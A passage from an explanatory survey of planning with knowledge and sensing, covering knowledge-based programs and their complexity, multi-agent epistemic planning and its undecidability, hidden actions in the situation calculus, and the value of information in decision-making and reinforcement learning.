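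Now suppose that there were also an ordinary loop-free plan for each number of variables, and that the size of these plans grew only polynomially. Anyone could then solve a 3SAT formula quickly and without any reasoning. They would follow the right plan, answer its questions about the clauses and see which declaration it led to. This would put 3SAT in P/poly, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it also receives a polynomially long piece of advice that depends only on the length of the input. Here the advice would be the plan. 3SAT might still lack a fast algorithm in the usual sense, because there might be no quick way to find the plan for each number of variables. But it would follow that all of NP is in P/poly.

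The proof therefore assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Whether P ≠ NP was still open in late November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue. Researchers had long regarded the analogue as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Lang and Zanuttini call the difference in size exponential, but the 3SAT argument shows only that it is more than polynomial. One can no longer strengthen the argument by assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time, because OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 takes less than that, though still far more than polynomial time (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

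An ordinary plan could be short if it used a loop to try assignments one by one, but 20 variables have about a million assignments to try. Zanuttini and colleagues rule out this plan by setting a deadline that leaves just enough time for the knowledge-based program. A table listing one action for each knowledge state would not be compact, because each formula puts the agent in a different knowledge state once it has read the clauses, and 9,120 possible clauses give 2⁹¹²⁰ formulas.

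### A program that counts with its knowledge

For programs that may contain loops, Lang and Zanuttini prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that knowledge-based ones are sometimes far shorter. The proof uses a program from their earlier *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2012) that takes the agent through every possible knowledge state of n fluents exactly once. There are 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 of these knowledge states, one for each non-empty set of states, so the program's only run has that many steps, counting each knowledge state as one step.

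With two fluents there are four states: both false, only the second true, only the first true, and both true. Four digits can represent a knowledge state, with a 1 for each state that the agent considers possible. The agent starts at 0001, knowing that both fluents are true, then moves to 0011, 0010, 0110 and so on. It stops at the 15th knowledge state, 1000, where it knows that both are false. Each step changes only one digit, an ordering called a Gray code.

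To add a state, the agent performs an action that either does nothing or puts the world into that state, without seeing which happened. To remove a state, it performs an action that turns that state into another already in the set. It works out which change comes next by testing what it knows. For example, it can find the last 1 in the string by testing whether it knows that the first fluent is false, then doing a similar test for the second.

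An ordinary program must be enormous to count this far. Its position at any moment consists of the values of its fluents and the instruction it has reached. A program that returns to the same position can loop forever, so one that always stops can take no more steps than it has positions. The clock for six fluents needs 19 auxiliary ones and runs for 2⁶⁴ − 1 steps. These 25 fluents have 2²⁵ combinations of values, or about 34 million, so an ordinary program using them would need about 550 billion instructions to run as long.

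To rule out a short ordinary program that reaches the same goal some other way, Lang and Zanuttini build a planning problem that an agent can solve only by performing the same actions in the same order, apart from some that do nothing. A non-sensing action out of order makes the goal unreachable, and a sensing action out of order reveals a fact that the agent must not know at the end.

### The cost of short programs

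An agent following an ordinary plan can look up its next action almost immediately. With a knowledge-based program, it must check whether a fact is true in every state consistent with its initial knowledge, actions and readings. Zanuttini and colleagues prove that finding the next action is complete for the complexity class Θ₂ᵖ. A computer can find the action in polynomial time if it can also call a solver for problems like 3SAT a small number of times, which grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. They consider this reasonable for many applications because such solvers have become very efficient, but they give no running times for robots.

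Designers may also want to know whether a short program exists, and whether a program they already have is correct. The table shows how hard these questions are. The polynomial hierarchy in its last column is a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and lies within PSPACE. Each level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every".

| Question | Loops allowed | No loops |
|---|---|---|
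| Does any knowledge-based program solve the problem? | 2-EXP-complete | 2-EXP-complete |
| Does one of size at most k solve it? | EXPSPACE-complete | complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Does this particular program solve it? | EXPSPACE-complete | complete for the second level |

A size limit makes the search easier because a short program is easy to guess, and most of the computation goes into checking it. The limit k counts towards the length of the problem, so it cannot be exponential in that length. Without loops, the question is roughly whether some short program ensures that, for every series of outcomes and readings, the agent ends up knowing that it has reached the goal. The knowledge tests along the way account for the third level.

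With loops, even a short program may run for a doubly exponential number of steps. A checker can simulate it in exponential memory by listing the states the agent considers possible and counting the steps. Lang and Zanuttini prove that checking can't be much easier in general. They combine a program that runs this long with one that picks actions at random. The combined program is correct only if no conformant plan exists for a given problem, so checking it is as hard as conformant planning.

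For programs without loops, checking an ordinary plan is in coNP, so it is probably easier than checking a knowledge-based program of the same length. But the ordinary plan for the same task may be far longer.

### When to do the reasoning

A designer can either work out the branches in advance or leave the agent to reason as it goes. Working them out in advance suits a controller that must react within a fixed time or has too little computing power for logical reasoning. It also suits a task that the agent will repeat many times from the same initial knowledge, because the reasoning then happens only once.

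Reasoning on the spot suits an agent with little storage or a poor connection. Lang and Zanuttini give the example of a rover on a distant planet that can receive plans only during short periods. It also suits tasks where the agent's initial knowledge varies, as in the computer game Minesweeper. The player clears a board of squares, some hiding mines, and each cleared square shows how many of its neighbours have mines. In Zanuttini and colleagues' program, the player keeps clicking every square that it knows to be safe until it knows that it has won. The same program applies to any opening position, whereas an ordinary plan needs separate branches for the numbers that might appear. The player never clicks on a mine, but gets stuck if it doesn't know of any safe square.

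Zanuttini and colleagues also argue that such programs are easier for people to read, explain and correct. That is plausible for Minesweeper, but a readable program can still be wrong. The loop in their 2020 version of the repair program handles only components whose condition the agent does not know. The agent knows from the start that component 1 is broken, so it never repairs that component. Lang and Zanuttini's 2013 rule avoids this mistake because it goes through all the components.

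A designer can go further and store only the description of the problem, leaving the agent to plan again before each action. This takes the least storage, but choosing a single action can be as hard as contingent planning.

The rover could also receive a short knowledge-based program and translate it into an ordinary plan before setting off. This saves transmission time and lets the rover react quickly later. If the full plan would not fit in its memory, the rover could translate only the next few steps or some of the branches, and translate the rest when it reaches that point in the plan.

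## What changes when several agents know, act and sense?

When several agents share a world, each may need to know what the others know, and its actions can change what they know. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a woman who plans to fetch her daughter's birthday present from the post office. She wants to have the parcel, to have her husband know that she has it so that he doesn't make a useless trip, and to keep her daughter from knowing. The last two goals are about other people's knowledge, so her plan has to take into account what each of them will see.

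*An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015) gives a standard example. Agents A, B and C are in a room with a box that contains a coin, and none of them knows which side of the coin is up. If A peeks into the box while B is watching, A learns which side is up. B learns that A now knows, but still doesn't know which side it is. The version in *DELPHIC* (2023) adds distracted agents, who do not see what the others do. If C is distracted, C still believes, now wrongly, that A does not know.

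### Combining worlds with events

Dynamic epistemic logic, developed in the late 1990s, describes all this with two models of the same kind. The first, an epistemic state, is a set of possible worlds with one accessibility relation for each agent. Before A peeks, there are two worlds, heads and tails, and no agent can tell them apart. To find what B knows about A's knowledge, one follows B's relation from the actual world and then A's relation from each world reached. A single model therefore covers knowledge about knowledge to any depth.

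An event model is a set of possible events, again with one accessibility relation for each agent. Each event has a precondition, and it may also have postconditions, which change facts about the world. The model for A's peek needs three events:

| If the event is ... | Precondition | A considers possible | B considers possible | C considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sees heads | heads is up | A sees heads | A sees heads, A sees tails | nothing happens |
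| A sees tails | tails is up | A sees tails | A sees heads, A sees tails | nothing happens |
| nothing happens | none | nothing happens | nothing happens | nothing happens |

The product update combines the two models. With Rᵢ for agent i's relation between worlds and Qᵢ for its relation between events:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which the precondition of event e is true in world w.
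- Agent i in (w, e) considers (w′, e′) possible if and only if w Rᵢ w′ and e Qᵢ e′.
- The facts in (w, e) are those in w, except where a postcondition of e changes them.

This resembles Bacchus and colleagues' rule for actions that an agent cannot tell apart, except that each agent has its own list of events that look alike to it.

Two worlds and three events make six pairs. The preconditions rule out two of them, since A cannot see tails when heads is up or the reverse. Four worlds remain:

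1. Heads is up and A saw it.
2. Tails is up and A saw it.
3. Heads is up and nothing happened.
4. Tails is up and nothing happened.

Suppose heads is in fact up, so that world 1 is the actual one.

| Agent | Possible worlds before the peek | Possible worlds after it | What the agent then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | heads, tails | 1 | heads is up |
| B | heads, tails | 1, 2 | A knows which side is up |
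| C | heads, tails | 3, 4 | A does not know which side is up |

B's belief about A is true because A can identify the side in both world 1 and world 2. C believes that A is still ignorant because A cannot tell world 3 from world 4.

C has ruled out the actual world, so C no longer has knowledge, only belief. Suppose A later announces to everyone, "I know which side is up." The announcement eliminates worlds 3 and 4, where A does not know this. C then considers no world possible and so believes everything, like the agent whose perfect sensor contradicted its beliefs. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) describes product update as well understood for agents whose knowledge is incomplete but true. Agents with false beliefs also need a way to revise them.

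Event models are laborious to write by hand because each must include every agent's view of what might be happening. Designers therefore use higher-level languages. For example, they state who is watching and that peeking reveals which side of a coin is up, and a program builds the event model.

### Planning what others will know

An epistemic planning problem consists of an initial epistemic state, a finite set of actions described by event models, and a goal that may refer to what agents know. A plan is a finite sequence of these actions that leads to a state where the goal is true.

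Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber give a small example in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*. The goal is for two agents to learn a fact p without either knowing that the other has learned it. Each agent can be told p privately, while the other thinks that nothing is happening. Telling them one after the other achieves the goal, but telling both at once would not, because each would see the other listening.

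### Why no algorithm can always find out whether a plan exists

A planner for one agent with n fluents has at most 2^(2ⁿ) knowledge states to search. With several agents, the number of states may have no limit. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues show this with the story of two generals who must attack together to win. The first general has decided to attack at dawn and sends a messenger to tell the second, but the enemy may capture the messenger.

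Suppose the messenger arrives. The second general now knows about the attack, but the first cannot rule out that the messenger was captured, in which case the second would still think there might have been no decision to attack. Modeling this takes three worlds: one where the message arrived, one where the messenger was captured, and one where there was no decision. The first general cannot tell arrival from capture, and the second cannot tell capture from no decision, so the worlds form a chain.

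If the second general sends the messenger back with a confirmation, the first learns that the message arrived, but the second doesn't know whether the confirmation got through. Each further delivery adds a world to the chain and a level to what the generals know about each other. After n deliveries there are n + 2 worlds. An n-level goal of the form "both know that both know ... that the attack is at dawn" therefore takes n deliveries. But the chain always ends in a world without a decision to attack, so the generals never reach common knowledge, where both know the fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

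Such a chain can serve as a memory. Bolander (2019), in *Epistemic Planning*, adds an action that shortens the chain by one world, so the chain's length works like a counter that actions can raise and lower. Some proofs that epistemic planning is undecidable encode a two-counter machine, as the proof for POMDPs does.

Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, uses Post's correspondence problem instead, which makes the construction easier to follow. Its input is a finite set of blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below. The task is to decide whether some row of these blocks, with repeats allowed, reads the same along the top and bottom. For example, placing a block with 0 above 01 before a block with 10 above 0 gives 010 on both lines. No algorithm can decide this for every set of blocks.

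Achilleos turns each set of blocks into a planning problem. The epistemic state contains two paths of worlds, one spelling out the top line and the other the bottom line. A plan has to do three things:

1. Add blocks. Each block has its own action, which lengthens the two paths by the block's two strings. The actions cannot change the facts in any world, so the state includes a supply of 0-worlds and 1-worlds for the product update to copy.
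2. End the adding, with an action that removes this supply.
3. Remove symbols from the end. "Remove 0" deletes the last world of both paths if both are 0-worlds, and "remove 1" does the same for 1-worlds. If either path ends differently, the action leaves a mark that no later action can erase.

The goal is reached when both paths are empty, there is no mark, and at least one block has been used. For the two blocks above, a plan adds the first and the second, ends the adding, and then removes 0, 1 and 0. In general, a plan exists if and only if the blocks have a match, so an algorithm for epistemic planning would also solve Post's problem.

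The proof uses only actions that change no facts about the world and whose preconditions have a modal depth of at most 1. Modal depth is how deeply "knows" is nested, so "A knows p" has depth 1 and "B knows that A knows p" has depth 2. Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber had already proved undecidability for depth 2 in *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning*. The case of depth 1 without changes of fact had been open for years, according to *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019).

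Two agents are enough for the result, even if their knowledge is always true and they have both kinds of introspection. For a single agent, whether planning is decidable depends on negative introspection, the property Hintikka rejected, which means that an agent always knows what it does not know. Achilleos shows that planning is decidable for one agent with this property. Without it, the agent can be unsure about its own knowledge, and about its knowledge of its knowledge, so the same long paths can arise as with two agents.

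### Restrictions that make planning decidable

The two generals' problem is decidable, although its epistemic states can grow without limit. Its preconditions mention only facts about the world, such as where the messenger is. The table shows how decidability depends on what preconditions mention, assuming that any change an action makes depends only on facts about the world.

| What preconditions may mention | Do actions change facts? | Deciding whether a plan exists |
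|---|---|---|
| only facts about the world | no | PSPACE-complete |
| only facts about the world | yes | decidable |
| also what agents know about those facts | no | undecidable |
| also what agents know about those facts | yes | undecidable |

For the second row, *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) gives an upper bound of (n + 1)-EXPTIME, where n is the modal depth of the goal. The bound on running time is doubly exponential for a goal of depth 1, and each additional level of depth adds another exponential.

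The actions in the first row are purely informational, like A's peek into the box. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber proved that planning with them is in EXPSPACE, meaning it takes at most exponential memory. Their proof uses the fact that the order of these actions doesn't affect the result, so a planner only has to decide how often to perform each one. It also uses the fact that repeating an action eventually stops having any effect that matters to the goal. If an action's event model has k events and the goal has modal depth n, repetitions beyond kⁿ have no further effect on whether the goal is reached. A's peek has three events, so for a goal of depth 2 the limit is 3² = 9. This is only an upper bound. Telling someone a fact privately, for example, achieves nothing more the second time.

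Charrier and colleagues later lowered the bound from EXPSPACE to PSPACE, the same class as classical planning. If every action is a public announcement of a fact, the problem is NP-complete.

This fragment excludes some ordinary conversation, because if agents may say only what they know, "A says p" has the precondition "A knows p", which has depth 1. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) does not restrict the form of actions, so it allows such statements. It obtains decidability instead by adding an axiom about how different agents' knowledge interacts.

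One can also give up private events. *Reasoning about Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete* (Ghosh, Ghosh and Schwarzentruber, 2025) studies a logic in which everyone sees the same observations and each world has a pattern of expected observations. For example, a drone near a border expects spruces and pines on both sides, cedars only on its own side and larches only on the other. It can't tell which side it is on from a spruce or a pine, but it can from a cedar. Deciding whether a formula of this logic can be true is 2-EXPTIME-complete. The same problem is undecidable for the usual logic of public announcements once formulas can refer to repeated announcements. Both results are about whether a formula can be true, not whether a plan exists.

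### How planners cope

Most practical goals need little nesting. The mother's plan depends on what her daughter knows, but hardly on what her daughter thinks her husband thinks she knows. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2025) uses this in a planner that reasons only up to a modal depth b. The planner simplifies each epistemic state to the smallest one that agrees with it on every formula up to that depth. For a fixed b, once the generals' chain is long enough, its far end no longer affects the simplified state, so the planner can recognise a longer chain as one it has already examined. If it finds no plan, it raises b and tries again, so any plan it finds requires the least depth of reasoning. The method is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists only when b may rise high enough, and in general no algorithm can work out how high that is.

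Other planners set a fixed limit on how deeply beliefs can nest and ban beliefs of the form "p or q", then translate the problem for a classical planner. They miss the same conclusions as single-agent planners that mark each fluent separately.

Even when epistemic states are small, a planner has to choose which ones to explore. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) train a graph neural network to guide this choice by predicting each state's distance to a goal state. This kind of network suits epistemic states because they are already graphs, with worlds as nodes and accessibility relations as labelled links. To produce training data, their program explores part of the search space of some example problems and labels each state with its distance to the nearest goal state found. Once the network is trained, the planner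 first explores the states with the lowest sum of predicted distance and steps already taken.

They compared this with breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before longer ones, on 66 problems not in the training data. Each problem had a ten-minute limit. The last three rows average the middle half of the results for problems both methods solved.

| | Learned estimate | Breadth-first search |
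|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 59 | 61 |
| States expanded | 64 | 242 |
| Time | 1.00 s | 0.92 s |
| Plan length | 7 | 6 |

The network's estimates are informative, since the planner expanded about a quarter as many states. But it was no faster and solved two fewer problems, because each estimate takes time. Briglia and colleagues expect a large gain from letting the network evaluate many states at once, which their program does not yet do. Both additional failures were in the Grapevine domain, where agents share secrets with some agents and hide them from others. Few action sequences work there, and problems that look alike may need very different plans.

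A network trained on only two kinds of problem also reduced the number of states on a wider set, from 389 to 288, but took about three times as long as breadth-first search. It solved 64 of another 75 problems, while the best of four hand-designed heuristics solved 62. The learned estimate is therefore about as good as the best existing ones and may be most useful alongside them.

### Agents that miss what others do

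In the model of A's peek, C was sure that nothing had happened. A more careful agent would realise that others may have acted while it wasn't paying attention, perhaps many times. Scherl and Levesque's axiom cannot represent such an agent, because the axiom makes everyone aware of every action. *Asynchronous Knowledge with Hidden Actions in the Situation Calculus* (Kelly and Pearce, 2015) replaces it with one that depends on what each agent observes.

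Their theory specifies which observations each action gives each agent in each situation. An action that gives an agent no observation is hidden from it. An agent's view is the sequence of its observations so far, leaving out all hidden actions. The new accessibility relation amounts to this:

K(agent, s′, s) if and only if every action in s′ was possible when it occurred, the agent has the same view in s′ and s, and the agent could not tell their initial situations apart.

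An agent that has observed nothing since noon must consider every sequence of actions that could have occurred since then without its noticing. A hidden action leaves the agent's knowledge unchanged, as it should. Kelly and Pearce point out that under an earlier axiom for hidden actions, by Lespérance and others, an action the agent had not noticed could change its knowledge.

Ordinary regression cannot handle the sequences of hidden actions because they can be arbitrarily long. Kelly and Pearce add a step that calculates a persistence condition, under which φ is true and will stay true until the agent observes something. To know φ after an observation, the agent must know that this condition holds, meaning that φ could not become false without the agent noticing.

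Their example has two hunters, Ann and Bob, in a dungeon with a monster called the Wumpus. The Wumpus never moves, and every room next to it smells. A hunter sees the other's actions when they are in the same room and hears them when they are in adjacent rooms. If someone shoots the Wumpus, its scream can be heard everywhere. Both hunters start in room 1, which doesn't smell. The Wumpus is in room 5. Rooms 2 and 4 are each next to both room 1 and room 5.

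| What happens | What Ann observes | What Ann then knows |
|---|---|---|
| Bob goes to room 2 | Bob leaving for room 2 | Bob is in room 2 |
| Bob calls out that his room smells | a call from the next room | room 2 smells |
| Ann goes to room 4 | a smell | the Wumpus is in room 5 |
| Ann shoots into room 5 | a scream | the Wumpus is dead, and Bob knows it |

While Ann is in room 1, she knows that Bob is still in room 2 because she would hear his footsteps if he left. The persistence condition for "Bob is in room 2" is that he is there and Ann is in room 2 or a room next to it. Once she goes to room 4, which is not next to room 2, the condition fails and she no longer knows where Bob is. She still knows that room 2 smells, because no action can change that. She can also know that Bob heard the scream without knowing where he is.

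Calculating a persistence condition means checking one hidden action ahead, then two, and so on until a further step makes no difference. In some theories the calculation never ends, but Kelly and Pearce show that it always ends if the domain is finite or if every action is visible to everyone. In the second case, their axiom gives the same knowledge as Scherl and Levesque's.

Kelly and Pearce's approach makes it easy to state general rules about who notices what. For example, a single formula can specify that every hunter sees every action in their own room. An agent can also work out what it knows from its own view, without knowing how many actions have occurred. In dynamic epistemic logic, the designer has to put the possible hidden events into the event models. A finite event model adds only finitely many possibilities at each step, so to allow for any number of hidden actions, the designer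 has to work out their combined effects beforehand.

False beliefs are easier to represent in dynamic epistemic logic, where the designer only has to link the real event to a different one for the agent being misled, such as C. In Kelly and Pearce's theory, by contrast, an agent that starts without false beliefs never acquires any. There, if C knew that A could peek unnoticed, C would have no opinion about whether A had seen the coin. That works for modelling a careful teammate, but a planner whose goal is for the daughter to believe there is no present needs a model in which she can be wrong.

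## When is it worth sensing before acting?

In the dungeon, Ann worked out where the monster was by walking into another room and smelling the air. Sensing of any kind takes time, energy or money, so an agent has to decide whether an observation is worth its price. To do this, it can calculate the value of information, which is how much the observation lowers the expected cost of what the agent does next:

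value of information = (expected cost of acting now) − (expected cost of acting after the observation)

Both terms assume that the agent chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, given its beliefs at the time. The second term averages over the possible observations and excludes the cost of observing. Observing is worthwhile if its value is greater than that cost.

### Paying to look at a door

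Suppose a robot wants a door to be open, and the door is equally likely to be open or closed. The robot loses 1 point for pressing the button, which reverses the door's state, 5 points for forcing the door open, and 10 points if the door ends up closed. It also loses c points each time it uses its sensor, which is right 80 per cent of the time and makes independent errors.

If p is the probability that the door is closed, the expected loss is 10p for leaving the door alone and 1 + 10(1 − p) for pressing. The loss for forcing is always 5. Bayes' rule gives p after each series of readings.

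| Readings so far | p | Leave it | Press | Force | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| open | 0.20 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| closed | 0.80 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| open, open | 0.06 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 5 | 0.6 |
| closed, closed | 0.94 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 5 | 1.6 |
| one of each | 0.50 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Acting at once costs 5. After one look, the robot's lowest remaining cost is 2 or 3 with equal probability, which averages 2.5. Looking therefore saves 2.5 on average, so the robot should look first if the cost of looking, c, is less than 2.5.

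Now suppose the robot may look at most twice. If the first reading is "closed", the second will also be "closed" with probability 0.68. The expected cost after a second look is 0.68 × 1.59 + 0.32 × 5 = 2.68. That is 0.32 less than 3, so the second look is worthwhile only if c is below 0.32. An observation has value only if it could change what the agent does, so a second look has no value if the first reading is "open". Another "open" would confirm that the robot should leave the door alone, and a "closed" would bring p back to 0.5, where leaving it alone is still as good as any other action.

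A perfect sensor would reduce the expected cost to 0.5, because the cost would be 0 if the door was open and 1 if it was closed. So no number of looks at this door can be worth more than 4.5.

### Why a free look cannot hurt on average

The second look after "open" was worth zero, and its value could not have been negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a short general proof of this in 1967, but the idea is older. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) draws attention to another forerunner, which Hosiasson published in 1931.

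Let P(s, e) be the probability that the state is s and the agent observes e, and let C(a, s) be the cost of action a in state s. In terms of costs, Good's theorem is:

Σₑ minₐ Σₛ P(s, e) C(a, s) ≤ minₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) C(a, s)

On the right, the agent chooses one action for all observations, and on the left it chooses a separate action for each. Choosing separately is never worse, because an agent that looks can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. It is better if at least one possible observation would make a different action strictly better.

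In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one sensor is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when adding random errors to the first sensor's readings could reproduce the second's. For example, reversing one in six of the robot's readings at random would turn its 80 per cent sensor into a 70 per cent one. If using either sensor carries no penalty, the 80 per cent one is therefore at least as good, whatever the penalties for pressing and forcing.

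These results are about averages, so a free look may still mislead on a particular occasion. For example, the robot may read "closed" at an open door, press the button and incur a penalty of 11.

### When a free look does hurt

Good's theorem depends on several conditions that Skyrms sets out. Looking must not change the state of the world or the actions available. Costello violates this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to check that it is dry, which uses up the match he needs later. The agent must also expect to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Someone who knows that they always pick the worst bet when well informed has good reason to stay ignorant.

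The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its actions. Some philosophers judge an action by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. Suppose the person may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as reliable for people who look. Whatever they see, they will then take both boxes, which is evidence that the opaque one is empty. Skyrms points out that people who judge actions as these philosophers do should therefore refuse to look, even for free.

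In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case. A clock has no markings and a single hand, which points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance reveals the direction only to within one position, so an observer who glances when the hand is at 53 can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two bets are on sale for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the number is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before glancing, the observer thinks each bet has a one-half probability of winning and buys neither. After glancing when the hand is at 53, the observer gives "even" a probability of two thirds, because two of the three remaining numbers are even, and so buys that bet and loses. Wherever the hand points, a glance leads the observer to buy the losing bet. The observer therefore knows in advance that glancing will lead to a 60-cent loss, even though the glance itself is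 free.

The problem arises because the observer cannot tell exactly what the glance has ruled out. Someone who knew that it had left only 52, 53 and 54 could work out that the hand was at 53. In the logic of knowledge, the accessibility relation is not transitive, because 53 is accessible from 52 and 54 from 53, but 54 is not accessible from 52. One may object that people can always tell what their evidence is, or that a glance would make the middle position much more probable than its neighbours, in which case the observer would buy the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow reply that the first claim is far from obvious, so the theorem is not the platitude it seems to be. A robot whose sensor displays a definite number avoids the problem, because it knows which reading it received.

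Free information can also hurt an agent that has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's theorem does not hold for such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a bet wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails. An agent that judges bets by their worst expected result accepts this bet because its expected value is 0.5. The agent knows nothing about whether a certain door is open. Someone offers to tell it whether "the coin shows heads" and "the door is open" have the same truth value. After either answer, the probability of heads may be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent will refuse the bet. By its present standards, it would do better not to hear the answer.

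### Pricing looks in a sequence

A standard POMDP can penalize sensing, because the designer can give each sensing action a negative reward. The best plan then takes into account both the penalty and how each sensing action affects later decisions, including decisions about further sensing. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl, 2025), which dates from 2002, works through an example.

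A working machine breaks down with probability 0.2 in each period and stays broken until the agent repairs it. A repair costs 5, and running a broken machine costs 10 per period. A free sensor is right 70 per cent of the time. The agent can also order a diagnostic test, which costs 1 and raises the accuracy of the next reading to 90 per cent. It cannot order a test and repair the machine in the same period.

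Kreidl calculated the best plan for six periods. The agent never orders a test in the last period, because the result would come too late to use. In the fifth, a test is almost worth its price. In the first four, the agent orders a test whenever it does not repair the machine. A test that improves accuracy by 20 percentage points is worth buying only if it costs less than about 1.2, and a test that costs 1 must improve accuracy by at least 15 points.

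If the probability of a breakdown is only 0.02, the agent tests when it is moderately unsure that the machine works, and neither tests nor repairs when it is confident. If the probability is 0.35 and running a broken machine costs 50, the agent tests when it is most confident that the machine works and stops testing at moderate levels of doubt, because a reassuring result is then both less likely and less trustworthy.

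An agent can also gain from using the results of earlier observations to choose the next one. Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin (2026), in *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits*, simulate a radar that has four looks to find a target in one of 16 cells arranged in a ring. Its beam covers nine cells at a time. The radar detects a target inside the beam with probability 0.9 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.05. It ended up confident and correct 74 per cent of the time with the best fixed sequence of directions, and 85 per cent of the time when it chose each direction based on the previous results.

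### Learning when to measure

Kreidl's agent knows all the probabilities in advance. An agent that does not know them can learn by trial and error when a measurement is worthwhile. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues studied an early version of this problem in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020). At each step, their agent chose an action and decided whether to measure the resulting state. Its score was its total reward minus a penalty for each measurement. While learning which actions worked, it also learned to predict their results, and gradually replaced measurements with predictions.

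They compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that measures the state after every step. In one simulation, an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes, and in the other, a taxi picks up and delivers passengers. The table shows averages per run.

| | Steps | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Lake, Q-learning | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Lake, learns when to measure | 18.5 | 10.5 |
| Taxi, Q-learning | 14.8 | 14.8 |
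| Taxi, learns when to measure | 15.3 | 12.1 |

The agent measured less but took more steps. In the taxi problem, each step carried a penalty of 1 and each measurement a penalty of only 0.01, so on these averages the extra half step added far more to the total penalty than the skipped measurements removed. The results show that an agent can learn to skip some measurements, but they are weaker evidence that it learns the right balance between measurements and steps.

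*Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with neural networks, gives a clearer result. In one task, the agent has to keep a pole balanced on a cart for 200 steps. It earns 1 per step and loses 0.3 per measurement, so an agent that balanced the pole perfectly and measured at every step would score 140. The trained agent scored about 170 by measuring at every other step. In a simulated Moon landing, another agent measured constantly at first, then at every other step, and not at all near the ground.

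In these studies, measuring is a separate choice. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) instead studies ordinary actions that sometimes reveal the state, each with its own probability. For example, a doctor may have to choose between a risky procedure that gives accurate information and a safer one that gives less. The agent plans a sequence of actions to follow until the state is next revealed. For one class of problems, the paper proves that such an agent can learn at the same rate as one that always sees the state. This agent is compared with the best plan available under the same limits on observation, so the result does not rule out a loss of reward from seeing less.

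### When measuring does lasting harm

Some measurements make later actions less effective, which a fixed penalty per measurement cannot represent. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider HeartSteps, a program that encourages physical activity. Each day it decides whether to send a survey about the user's commitment to being active, and then whether to suggest a walk. The survey helps it decide about the walk, but too many surveys make users less engaged, so later suggestions work less well.

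Gao and colleagues prove that the advantage of measuring is the sum of two parts:

- The immediate effect is what the agent gains by choosing its next action with the state known. It is never negative, for the same reason that a free look cannot hurt.
- The delayed effect is what the measurement itself does to future rewards. It can be negative and can outweigh the first part.

The experiments used 42 simulated users, each based on data from a real participant, and each experiment was repeated 50 times. When surveys did no harm, sending one every day worked best, and an agent that learned when to send them did almost as well. When surveys did slight harm, the learning agent did best if the user's commitment made enough difference to whether a suggestion would help. Otherwise, never sending surveys was better. When surveys did more harm, never sending them was also best over the whole trial.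 The learning agent earned less reward early on, before it had learned that surveys were harmful, although its rewards later grew faster.

### Doing without a look

An agent can often do without sensing by choosing an action that works in every state, such as forcing the door. The lower the cost of that action, the less a look is worth. If forcing cost 3 instead of 5, one look at the door would be worth 0.5 instead of 2.5, and if forcing cost 2, the look would be worth nothing. Repairing the machine in Kreidl's example also works in every state, and if breakdowns are frequent enough, the best plan is to repair it in every period without testing.

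An agent can also use memory in place of sensing. In Ryabchenko and Mou's model, everything the agent can know about the present state is contained in the last state it saw and its actions since then. If every action has a definite effect, this information determines the present state exactly. Otherwise, the agent becomes less certain with every step. Memory helps only if the agent can use it. In the 2021 experiments, the simplest agents had only the last measured state and could skip just one measurement at a time when balancing the pole, while agents whose networks had a memory cut their measurements by more than half.

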